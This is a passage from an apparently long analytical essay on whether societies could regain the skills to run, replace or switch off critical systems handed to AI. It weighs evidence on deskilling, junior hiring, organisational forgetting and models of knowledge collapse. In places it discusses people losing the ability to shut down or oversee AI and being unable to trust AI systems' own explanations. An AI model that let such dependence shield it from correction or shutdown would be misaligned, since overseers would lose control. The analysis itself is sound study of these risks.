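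According to these findings, the new platform was poorly prepared. They do not show that anyone had forgotten how the old one worked, so the case is only indirect evidence about lost understanding. But it does illustrate that investigators can tell a replacement is incomplete only if they know what a complete one would do. TSB could draw on an existing service and the people at Lloyds who ran it. In the payment example, the fullest description of what the network does may be the network itself. Engineers could build a new one from the law and the banks' stated needs, then learn from customer complaints what they had left out.

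Testing is the usual way to find such gaps before customers do. FStech's *TSB publishes damning IT migration review* reports that Sabis, Sabadell's technology arm, recommended testing only one of the data centres to avoid interrupting cash machines. Computer Weekly describes a more cautious IBM project, in which the team ran several trial migrations, reversed them and fixed the faults. It then opened the new platform to team members, other staff and selected customers before anybody else. Migrating in stages requires keeping the old system running during the move, being able to return to it, and being able to compare it with the new one.

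TSB ended up with a working system, although replacing the old one was expensive and humiliating for the bank and harmed customers. The bank took direct control of its technology operations, and by the time the review appeared it claimed that its incident rate was no worse than the rest of the industry's. Its failure is therefore not evidence that a loss of understanding is permanent.

### Too entangled to switch off

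*Superintelligence Strategy* gives a reason to expect that people will lose the ability to switch AI systems off, replace them or do their work by hand. Firms that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind those that do. Once AI systems set the pace of business, firms need still more AI to keep up, and systems that began by writing emails end up running supply chains too large for any person to manage. The paper calls a late stage of this process irreversible entanglement, when infrastructure and markets cannot be separated from AI without risking collapse. People could still switch the systems off, but doing so would cut off their own livelihoods, and the harm it would cause keeps growing. The paper compares this with power grids, which no country can shut off without immense harm.

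If this is right, each option is lost for a different reason. Nobody will press a switch that does more damage than the fault it is meant to stop. Manual work becomes unworkable as the volume grows and the staff who could do it disappear. Replacing the system is difficult because one that people understand may be too slow to compete, and because people who depend on a service every minute will not let anyone interrupt it for tests. TSB's cash machines are a small example of that last problem.

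The argument is about incentives, and *Superintelligence Strategy* does not estimate how much damage switching off would come to cause, or how soon. The comparison with power grids also supports a milder conclusion than the paper draws. No country can do without its grid, yet operators disconnect parts of grids when they need to, and Ukrainian crews ran part of one by hand. The harm from switching off depends heavily on how much must be shut down at once. A country whose payment network handled wages, shop purchases and bank transfers as separate services could suspend one of them for a week. It could not do so if a single AI system ran all three and nobody knew which parts of the system ran which service.

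People who switch off an AI system before building its successor have to finish the successor before the outage becomes unbearable. If the old and new systems can run side by side, people can avoid an outage by moving one bank or one region at a time while the AI system serves the rest. This is the most promising answer to entanglement, but it requires the AI system to keep working properly while people take away its tasks, and engineers to know enough about the connections to move one region without disrupting the others.

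Running two systems side by side does not solve the problem of competition. Banks that must use a slower network that engineers understand may lose business to foreign rivals that need not. A government can accept that disadvantage, at least for transfers between its own banks, where an extra hour of settlement does little harm. Fraud detection is harder, because criminals with AI can vary their methods faster than human investigators can add responses, which is the problem Ashby described. The military case is hardest. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a force without AI would be outmatched, so a government could not remove AI from its military without endangering the country. Premise 5 is therefore most plausible for systems that face an opponent who also uses AI, and much weaker for ordinary payment systems.

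## How skills and institutions decay once machines do the work

Running a service by hand and building a replacement both require people who know the work. Premise 2 is that such people disappear where AI runs critical systems. Experienced people could lose skills they no longer use, newcomers might never acquire them, or organisations could forget how to do things their members once did together. In the payment example, an engineer who has not touched the fraud rules for five years might recover her skill with a few weeks of practice. If she has left and nobody was hired and trained to succeed her, the organisation has no one whose skill practice could restore.

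### Experienced people who stop practising

The most direct evidence that experienced people lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology of doctors' unaided work at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. Once the centres had the system, doctors used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. The study looked only at examinations without AI, 795 from the three months before the system arrived and 648 from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Zhou (2025) reviews the study for other specialists in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

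The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of unaided examinations before the system arrived and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the loss may have been small or large. The average number of advanced adenomas they found, the more dangerous kind, stayed the same.

The study was observational, and something other than AI may have changed between the two periods. Zhou notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they search for adenomas. If they were busier in the second period and hurried, detection could have fallen without any loss of skill. The share of patients who were women also fell, from 62 to 55 per cent. That should have raised detection, because adenomas were more common in men, but the patients may have differed in other ways that nobody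 measured.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was gone. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 per cent of examinations before they had AI, 39.5 per cent with it, and 36.3 per cent after it was gone. For the six experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent. Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases.

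The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations when the study measured their unaided work, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on the system, since it did not raise their detection rate. The trial was also too small to rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio between the first and last phases runs from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall in their detection rate from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one.

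Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' unaided detection did not decline over three years of AI use, which a commentary on their work, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors also gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. The review *Augmentation or erosion?*, which covers clinical work more broadly, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

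Airline pilots have long worked with heavy automation. For the 2014 paper *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Casner and colleagues thought that keeping these skills might depend on how actively pilots followed what the automation was doing.

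A simulator study of sixteen pilots cannot show how well the same people would have flown before automation. But if the pattern is general, it would make regaining control of a complex system harder, because the skills that faded are close to understanding as defined here. A pilot can still hold an aircraft level without being able to work out where it is. Likewise, an engineer might remember how to change a setting in the payment network long after forgetting what the change would do.

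### Newcomers who never learn

AI may also prevent people from learning a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin, researchers working with Anthropic, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library of Python code that none of them had used. Half of the programmers, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant capable of writing the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

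The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower than those without it, on a 27-point scale. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17 per cent difference, although 4.15 is about 15 per cent of 27. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, a skill people need to supervise AI-written code. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, because some members spent many minutes writing questions to the AI.

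Quiz scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Four programmers had it do all the coding and averaged 39 per cent. Two others had it write the code, then asked it questions about that code, and averaged 86 per cent. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the higher scorers may simply have been more curious. Still, the difference is a reason not to assume that all AI assistance affects learning in the same way.

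The session took about an hour and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so the study shows that people learned less that day, but not whether they would still know less after a year on the job. In an early pilot, 35 per cent of those told to work without AI used it anyway, which suggests that employers who want staff to practise without AI will need to do more than tell them to.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and distinguished those who used AI instead of practicing from those who used it alongside practice. Both groups can submit the same AI-assisted solution online,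 but the results of in-person contests that ban AI are consistent with only the second group having acquired the skill. An employer that looks only at finished work could therefore fail to notice that its trainees are not learning.

Some young people may never get the job in which they would have learned. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. Their August 2026 update compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the 40 per cent of occupations most exposed to AI with workers of the same age in other occupations. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the others. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced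 workers show no comparable gap.

The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist their own work. This is roughly what premise 2 predicts for the early stages of atrophy, when firms keep their experts but stop recruiting successors.

However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these patterns without claiming that AI caused them. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations falls 18 points behind that in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees halves the gap to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well leaves 8 points, which is not statistically significant. It is hard to know whether to adjust for education, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach,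 so the adjustment may remove part of AI's effect. The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 2 points in the American Community Survey, which is not clearly different from zero, compared with 13 points in the payroll sample.

Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. The occupations most exposed to AI are also the most suited to working from home. When Lambert and Schindler estimate both effects together, the effect of remote work remains, while the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero. The fall also began too early for AI to be the whole explanation. According to a blog post on their results,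 *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the junior share of new hires was already about 5 percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap of about 15 points after adjusting for remote work, and think the studies differ because of their data.

*Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026), a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, attributes 64 per cent of the recent rise in unemployment among young graduates to remote work. It argues that managers find it harder to train and mentor people they rarely meet, so firms become reluctant to hire beginners. If that is right, the decline in junior hiring is poor evidence that AI causes atrophy, and a return to the office might reverse much of the decline. Whatever its cause, the decline would have the same effect on a profession's knowledge while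 it lasted, because experienced staff would pass on less of what they know.

The economist Enrique Ide examined that effect in a 2025 paper, *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*. In his model, beginners learn tacit knowledge, which written records do not capture, by working alongside experts. When AI takes over entry-level tasks, output rises immediately because experts can do more on their own. But fewer beginners work beside them, so the next generation of experts knows less. Ide's rough calculations suggest that this could lower long-run growth in the United States by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points a year. Over 40 years, the higher figure would leave output about 13 per cent below where it would otherwise be. These are projections from a model, and even in the worst case the country would still have experts, though they would know less.

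### Organisations that forget

An organisation can lose knowledge even if no individual forgets anything, because people leave, teams break up and routines lapse. Lanier Benkard measured something like this in *Learning and Forgetting*, published in 2000. He used Lockheed's records of the labour that went into each L-1011 TriStar, an airliner of the 1970s and early 1980s. Manufacturers normally need less labour per aircraft as they build more of them. But when Lockheed cut production of the TriStar, the labour needed for each one went up again. Benkard explained this by letting the company's stock of experience decay:

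*E*<sub>*t*</sub> = *δE*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *q*<sub>*t*−1</sub>

Here *E*<sub>*t*</sub> is the stock of experience in month *t*, measured in aircraft, *q*<sub>*t*−1</sub> is the number of aircraft built in the previous month, and *δ* is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. Without forgetting, *δ* would be 1 and the stock would be the number of aircraft built so far. Benkard estimated *δ* at about 0.96. If production stopped, 0.96<sup>*n*</sup> of the stock would remain after *n* months, which is about 61 per cent after one year and about 9 per cent after five.

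A firm that lost 91 per cent of its stock of experience could still build aircraft, but each one would take more labour. A common rule of thumb for aircraft is that labour per unit falls by 20 per cent each time experience doubles. On that rule, a firm that stopped production for one year would need about 17 per cent more labour per aircraft when it started again. A firm that stopped for five years, and so lost the 91 per cent, would need about 2.2 times as much. A steeper learning curve would make these increases larger. Each aircraft the firm then built would add to its experience.

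The formula also covers an organisation that hands over most of a task but not all of it. At a constant output of *q* a month, experience settles at *q* / (1 − 0.96), or 25 months' worth of production. If people in a payment company kept handling a tenth of the faults themselves, their experience would fall towards a tenth of its former level, and if they handled none, it would fall towards zero. This assumes that knowledge of payment faults decays as knowledge of aircraft assembly did, which nobody has shown. Benkard studied one product of one company, and he inferred forgetting from labour hours rather than testing what workers knew.

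Much of a profession's knowledge belongs to no company. For years, programmers have asked and answered questions on Stack Overflow, a website anyone can read. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) cites a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable websites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. The number has continued to fall since. In a model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, such a decline can cause further decline, but the Stack Overflow figures do not test that model.

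Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers could be discussing the same problems in private chats and company wikis, where researchers cannot count them. That would be much better than losing the knowledge, but it would still do some harm, because a public website is far easier to search than many private conversations. A fall in questions may also mean only that people no longer need to ask simple ones that the site had already answered many times.

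### Relearning and compulsory practice

People may use some of the time that AI saves to learn other things. Kallel and El Louadi cite workplace studies in which customer-support staff and professional writers worked faster with AI, and they argue that such people might turn to harder problems and share what they find. If so, general knowledge might grow. But those studies measured output, not how people used the time they saved. It also matters which knowledge grows. People who became better at designing financial products would still be unable to repair the payment network's fraud rules if none of them had studied those rules.

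People who once had a skill usually regain it faster than they first acquired it. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus showed this on himself in 1885 by memorising lists of meaningless syllables and timing how long he took to learn them again. After 31 days he could consciously recall almost nothing, yet relearning took about a fifth less time. Skills that people have practised for years should last better than meaningless syllables. This is good reason to expect a retired payment engineer could be useful within weeks, but a country whose last trained engineers have died has nobody left to relearn the skill.

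Regulators can also require practice. Airline pilots in the United States may carry passengers only if they have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and they must repeat simulator training and tests throughout their careers. These rules exist because the industry knows that automation leaves pilots with little practice. Casner's findings suggest that the rules should also cover the thinking involved in manual flight, since a pilot can make three good landings without working out the aircraft's position unaided. Few occupations outside aviation, medicine and the armed forces have any such requirement, and software companies have no legal duty to keep training people.

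### How far the decay has gone

Evidence that experienced workers lose their skills is limited. One endoscopy study found an uncertain decline over three months, a Norwegian trial found no loss, and airline pilots show some weak spots after decades of automation. Short experiments in programming and puzzle-solving show fairly clearly that beginners learn less when they let AI do the work. American firms have been hiring fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI for more than three years, perhaps because of AI. Benkard's evidence that organisations forget covers a longer period, but it comes from a fall in production, not from automation. None of this research covers what happens to a critical service, such as electricity or payments, after its staff have handed it over to AI.

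Skill loss is hard to detect partly because of how skills are measured. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that large data sets record how people use the skills they already have, while studies of whether people are forming new skills are too small to represent a workforce. A profession could stop training skilled successors and still look healthy in the employment figures for years, because its experienced members would still be working.

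Even so, premise 2 requires a much deeper loss than anyone has observed. A profession of 1,000 people with 40-year careers needs to hire 25 beginners a year to replace those who retire. If it hired 19 per cent fewer, about 20 a year, it would still have about 810 members after 40 years. If it hired nobody, it would have about 500 after 20 years, and the youngest would be in their forties. A country that noticed the problem then could still ask them to teach. No one would be left to teach only if recruitment stopped almost completely for most of a working lifetime.

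The calculation treats the members as interchangeable, but individual parts of a system could lose their last experts much sooner, as in the earlier example of a system with 100 parts.

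## Models in which lost knowledge does not come back by itself

Forgetting becomes a trap only when the amount of practice depends on how much knowledge is left. In Benkard's formula for the TriStar, experience settles at a level set by monthly output, so it recovers when output recovers. But suppose young engineers join the payment company only while its senior engineers are good enough to learn from. If there are plenty of good seniors, recruits keep arriving and the profession renews itself. If there are few, recruits stay away, the last seniors retire, and the profession shrinks further. The profession therefore has two stable states, separated by a tipping point, a level of knowledge below which knowledge keeps declining and above which it maintains itself.

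### A shared stock that needs constant effort

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which lost knowledge does not come back by itself. In the model, a good decision takes two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is useful to everybody, such as how a disease works. Context-specific knowledge concerns one case, such as a particular patient's symptoms. The two are complements, meaning that each is more useful to someone who has the other. A doctor who has recorded every symptom still cannot treat a patient if nobody knows what causes the disease.

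The same effort produces both kinds of knowledge. A doctor who puzzles over a hard case learns about her patient and also learns something other doctors could use. She makes the effort for the patient's sake, since her own contribution to medicine is too small to affect her. In the model, AI gives advice about the particular case. The better the advice, the less she gains from working the case out herself, so she makes less effort and her profession learns less as a by-product.

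Acemoglu and colleagues write *X* for the stock of general knowledge, measured as the precision of the community's shared estimate of some changing fact (precision is one divided by the variance). From one period to the next, the stock follows

*X*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = 1 / (Σ<sup>2</sup> + 1 / (*X*<sub>*t*</sub> + *λ*<sub>G</sub>*I* *e*<sub>*t*</sub>))

Here *I* is the size of the community that pools its findings, *e* is the effort each member makes, and *λ*<sub>G</sub> is how much general knowledge a unit of effort yields. Effort raises the stock of general knowledge from *X* to *X* + *λ*<sub>G</sub>*Ie*. Then the world changes, which adds Σ<sup>2</sup> to the variance and makes some of that knowledge outdated. A community that stopped learning would therefore know less each period, even if nobody forgot anything.

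People choose the effort at which a little more would cost as much as it gained them:

Δ<sub>X</sub> *G*(*X*) *λ*<sub>I</sub> *g*(*σ*<sup>−2</sup> + *λ*<sub>I</sub>*e* + *τ*<sub>A</sub>) = *e*<sup>*α*−1</sup>

The right-hand side is the burden of a little more effort, and *α* sets how steeply that burden rises. On the left, Δ<sub>X</sub> is the value of getting both the general and the particular judgement right. The probability of getting the general one right is *G*(*X*) = 2Φ(√*X*) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The bracket adds up what a person already knew about the particular case (*σ*<sup>−2</sup>), what she learns through effort (*λ*<sub>I</sub>*e*), and what she learns from the AI (*τ*<sub>A</sub>, the AI's accuracy). The function *g* is the slope of *G*, and it falls as the bracket grows.

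So accurate AI reduces effort. A shortage of general knowledge also reduces effort, because *G*(*X*) multiplies the whole benefit. Less effort then means less general knowledge in the next period, which reduces effort again.

### Why the number is one quarter

Whether this loop ends in collapse depends on what happens when *X* is small. Changes in the world then remove about Σ<sup>2</sup>*X*<sup>2</sup> from the stock each period, so the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to *X*<sup>2</sup>. But *G*(*X*) is proportional to √*X* for small *X*, so under the effort condition people choose effort *e* proportional to *X*<sup>1/(2(*α* − 1))</sup>.

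If that power is greater than 2, the effort people choose to make falls faster than the effort needed as the stock shrinks, so a small stock shrinks towards zero. This happens when *α* − 1 is below 1/4. With *α* = 1.2, for example, the power is 2.5, and halving a small stock cuts the effort needed to a quarter of its former level but cuts the effort people make to about 18 per cent of its former level. When the power is greater than 2, the collapsed state, with no general knowledge and no effort, is locally stable, because a community close to it slides back after any small improvement.

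When *α* − 1 is above 1/4, better AI still lowers the stock, possibly by a lot, but there is no trap. Any positive stock grows back to its former level once the AI is gone.

### A worked example

This example uses *α* = 1.2, Δ<sub>X</sub> = *λ*<sub>I</sub> = 1, *σ*<sup>−2</sup> = 0.1, Σ<sup>2</sup> = 0.1 and *λ*<sub>G</sub>*I* = 100. These values are illustrative and do not come from data. Without AI, each person makes an effort of about 0.155, which adds 15.5 to the stock. A stock of 6.9 rises to 22.4 and then falls back to 1 / (0.1 + 1/22.4), which is 6.9 again. Repeating the calculation for better AI gives the following levels.

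| AI accuracy *τ*<sub>A</sub> | Tipping point | Good steady state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000015 | 6.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.007 | 3.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| above about 0.52 | none | none |

As AI becomes more accurate, the good state falls and the tipping point rises until the two meet. Above that accuracy, every community declines, however much it knew at the start. The AI need not be especially good for this to happen. At an accuracy of 0.52, someone who makes no effort judges her own case correctly about 57 per cent of the time.

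If AI with an accuracy of 1 arrives in a community with a stock of 6.9, the stock falls to 4.1, 2.9 and 2.3 in the next three periods, and to about 1.0 after nine. Before the AI, people got both judgements right 38 per cent of the time. This rises to 70 per cent when the AI arrives, then falls to 48 per cent after nine periods and below 38 per cent after 18. Each period in the model brings a new group of people, so those who adopt the AI benefit from it while the loss falls on later groups.

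### Moratorium, then a cap

Acemoglu and colleagues also work out a remedy. A regulator first suppresses the AI's recommendations completely, so people go back to learning for themselves and the stock of knowledge rises past the tipping point. The regulator then allows AI again but permanently limits its accuracy to the level that makes people best off in the long run. If the stock is still high enough, the first step is unnecessary.

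In the example, the stock of knowledge falls to 0.1 after roughly a hundred periods at an accuracy of 1. Capping accuracy at 0.5 is then too late, because the stock is already below the tipping point for that accuracy, which is about 0.2. But a single period without AI raises the stock to 0.3, and after that the cap is enough. If AI stays off, a stock of 0.2 climbs to 1.0, 4.7, 6.6 and 6.9 in successive periods.

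Collapse in the model is therefore permanent only if people keep using the AI. A moratorium lets the stock recover as long as the stock is still above the tipping point for a world without AI. In the example, that point is so low that the stock would take more than six million periods to fall to it, though other parameter values would raise the tipping point. A moratorium could not help if the stock were exactly zero, because effort would then bring no benefit, but the stock never reaches zero in a finite time.

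The remedy assumes that people can switch the AI off and lose only its advice. In the model, they do not need it to settle payments or supply electricity while they relearn, so Premise 5 is false from the start. Kallel and El Louadi also doubt that a cap on accuracy is feasible, because no company wants to make its own product worse, and governments would have to agree on limits that are hard to define and harder to check. They think limits within particular professions are more realistic, because several already have rules on how advice may be given.

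### What the collapse model leaves out

The baseline model assumes that AI adds no general knowledge, which Kallel and El Louadi regard as its weakest assumption. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has given biologists a large body of results that anyone can use. Acemoglu and colleagues also extend the model so that AI supplies some general knowledge of its own each period. The stock of general knowledge then cannot fall to zero, although better advice still lowers it.

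A small contribution from AI would keep the stock from vanishing. If AI in the example added 0.1 to the stock each period, less than 1 per cent of what people contributed before, the stock would settle near 1.0 at an accuracy of 1, because a small stock loses very little to change. But 1.0 is far below 6.9, and people who relied on that contribution would have a much poorer general understanding than their predecessors.

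AI could also help people pool what they learn, which would amount to a larger *I*. In another extension, which allows for this, the stock of knowledge still disappears as AI improves unless pooling grows fast enough. With *α* = 1.2, the effective size of the community would have to grow about twelvefold for each additional unit of accuracy. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) find in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that an AI system that is trained on people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them reliably improves learning only if it updates slowly enough. Systems trained on local or specialised material do better than a single global one.

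Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is the same age and learns for the same reason. Real communities include older people who have spent decades acquiring expertise and now mainly want to pass it on, and AI advice does not remove that motive. Robbins notes that their contribution would have the same mathematical effect as knowledge supplied by AI, so knowledge would not stay at zero. This is a good objection to the prediction of total collapse over one or two generations. It is weaker over a longer period, because the old experts of 2070 are today's beginners, who will have little to pass on if they learn little.

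The trap depends on how strongly effort responds to its rewards, which nobody has measured. The condition that *α* − 1 is below 1/4 means that the elasticity of effort, 1/(*α* − 1), is above 4, so a 10 per cent fall in the benefit of effort would have to reduce effort by more than a third. That would be a drastic response from a surgeon who could lose her licence, but perhaps not from someone who answers strangers' programming questions in their spare time. Kallel and El Louadi expect large differences between occupations and propose to estimate the response by following teams as they receive AI assistants at different times. They also predict that AI advice will get worse once general knowledge becomes scarce. Acemoglu and colleagues' recursion holds the accuracy of the advice fixed, so it leaves out this decline, which would give people some reason to learn again.

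### Copying whoever seems to be doing well

A population can also become trapped at low skill because people copy one another. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026), each person either works alone or uses AI, and tends to adopt the method of whoever earns more. Working alone builds skill and using AI erodes it. The model has two stable states, one with few AI users and high skill, the other with many AI users and low skill.

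In Frigerio and colleagues' main example, most people switch to AI once AI-assisted work is worth about 93% as much as an expert's unaided work, but they do not switch back until it is worth only about 33% as much. Between those values, most people may be using AI or working unaided, depending on the population's past. Competition for originality narrows this range, because AI-assisted work loses value when everybody's work looks alike. They therefore find that more varied AI output can make widespread adoption harder to reverse.

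Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, explains the gap between the two values by following the first person who gives up AI. She has lost her skill, so she earns little at first and nobody wants to copy her. If she goes back to AI before she has relearned enough, nobody follows her. In a version without competition for originality, people abandon AI only when its value is below 0.32, or below 0.49 if they relearn twice as fast. How fast skills decay does not change this threshold, so even precise measurements of forgetting would not show whether a population can return.

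Faster decay makes it easier to fall into the trap. Lambiotte simulates a temporary boost, such as a period of low prices, that doubles the value of AI from 0.6 to 1.2. Everyone goes back to working alone if the boost lasts 15 units of time (one unit is the average time before a person reconsiders their method), but every simulated population stays with AI if it lasts 17. If people reconsider weekly, those boosts last about three and a half months and just under four. Halving the rate of decay raises the critical length of the boost from 16 units to 21.

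Lambiotte also finds that average skill is a poor guide to the outcome, because two populations with the same average skill and the same number of AI users can end up in opposite states. In one set of simulations, skill held by people who still worked without AI affected the outcome about three times as much as the same skill held by AI users, who were losing it. So a count of qualified payment engineers would be of little use unless it also included how many still did the work without AI.

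Neither model is fitted to data. The people in them never learn a skill because they expect to need it later, and no government pays them to learn. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), another model of dependence on AI, calls the process beyond its threshold "self-reinforcing and irreversible", but "irreversible" there describes what its equations do when nobody changes the conditions. A government that subsidised relearning would change them, and in Lambiotte's model such a change decides whether people can return.

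### Too few people to learn from

A population can lose skills, even without machines, if too few people share what they know. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) proposes this as an explanation for the archaeological record of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and spear-throwers.

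Some of the difference seems to be due to loss. At one site, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago, and no bone tools from about 3,500 years ago onwards. Fish bones vanish from sites all over the island by 3,800 years ago. Tasmanians were still not eating fish when Europeans came, although mainland people a few hundred kilometres away had never stopped. Meanwhile, Tasmanian stone tools improved slightly.

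In Henrich's model, every member of a generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the one before. Most do worse, and the most common result falls short by an amount *a*. But results vary, with a spread *b*, and in a large group somebody is likely to surpass the original. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is

Δ*z* = *b*(0.577 + ln *N*) − *a*

where *N* is the number of learners. Skill is steady when *N* equals e<sup>*a*/*b* − 0.577</sup>. Above this critical population size it improves, and below it declines.

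If *b* is 1, and *a* is 4 for a simple skill and 7 for a complex one, the simple skill needs about 31 learners to avoid decline and the complex one about 616. If isolation then reduces a network of 2,000 learners to 300, the simple skill keeps improving, but the complex one goes from gaining 1.2 per generation to losing 0.7. This matches the pattern Henrich wanted to explain, in which Tasmanians kept or improved their simple stone tools while more demanding crafts disappeared.

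The number of learners enters the model only through its logarithm, so modest cuts have little effect. A profession that shrank by 19 per cent would lose 0.21*b* per generation, which matters only for skills already close to the threshold. One that shrank from 1,000 people to 10 would lose 4.6*b*. The number of experts a country should pay to keep in practice depends partly on how hard their skill is to copy.

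In Henrich's equation, the change in skill does not depend on the current level of skill. Skill therefore has a critical population size but, unlike the stock in the collapse model, no tipping point of its own. If the population grew past the critical size again, skill would begin to rise from whatever level remained. Recovery would fail only if nothing were left to copy, or if the loss of skill kept the population small. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* presents a later model of cultural change in which techniques do affect population size. When groups meet and combine their techniques, some of the new combinations let the population grow, and a larger population can maintain more techniques.

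### Was it really population size?

The anthropologist Dwight Read, one of many critics of Henrich's explanation, questioned whether Tasmanian technology was a failure or simply adequate for life on the island. Henrich (2006) replied that by "skill" he had also meant knowledge. The archaeologist Bassett suggested that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered. Henrich answers that this would only mean Tasmanians never developed fishing, which he finds as puzzling as losing it. The difference matters for irreversibility, however, because if Tasmanians never fished, fishing is not an example of a loss that lasted four thousand years.

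Comparisons between societies also give mixed results. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found that among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had more varied and more complex tools. *Expanding the causal menu* describes surveys of hunter-gatherers, who are the better comparison for Tasmania, in which the risk of going hungry predicts the complexity of tools better than population density does. It also quotes a review by Collard and others finding that more than two-thirds of the tests so far did not support the population hypothesis. Tasmania is therefore at best weak evidence that a shortage of learners caused the losses, and so weak evidence that AI could cause a similar loss, though the model may still be right about how copying works.

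Even on Henrich's account, the loss lasted as long as it did because Tasmanians were isolated and had no written instructions. A society that had lost its payment engineers would have both manuals and neighbours. The collapse model also has something like neighbours, because Acemoglu and colleagues divide the population into "islands" that each pool their own knowledge. An island that kept AI out could in principle teach the others, but in the model every island uses AI of the same accuracy and starts with the same stock of knowledge, so they all decline together and none knows more than the rest.

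## Needing an automated system in order to understand it

A society that had lost its payment engineers would still have the network and the AI systems that run it. The obvious way to start relearning how the network works would be to ask those systems. Under premise 3, people would have no other way to learn, and under premise 4, they could not rely on the answers.

Premise 3 describes a bootstrapping dependence, which can be more or less strict. The mildest form is a matter of convenience, where people could work out the answer without the system but would rather not, like programmers who hand an unexplained bug back to the AI system that wrote the code. The dependence is time-bound if people could work out the answer without the system, but not before they need it. It is absolute if they could never work it out without the system.

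Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI labour may be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee. Speed and size alone make people depend on an automated system to understand it only when time is short, since more readers or more weeks would help. Complexity could make that dependence absolute, but only if people cannot divide the system into parts and study them one at a time.

It also matters which system people depend on. If people use a rival company's AI model to read the payment network's code, the model's faults do little harm unless they make it miss faults in the network. For this purpose, two systems are independent if a fault in one does not make the other more likely to miss it.

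Engineers have met this kind of circle before, and in at least three cases they found a way out.

### A compiler built with a compiler

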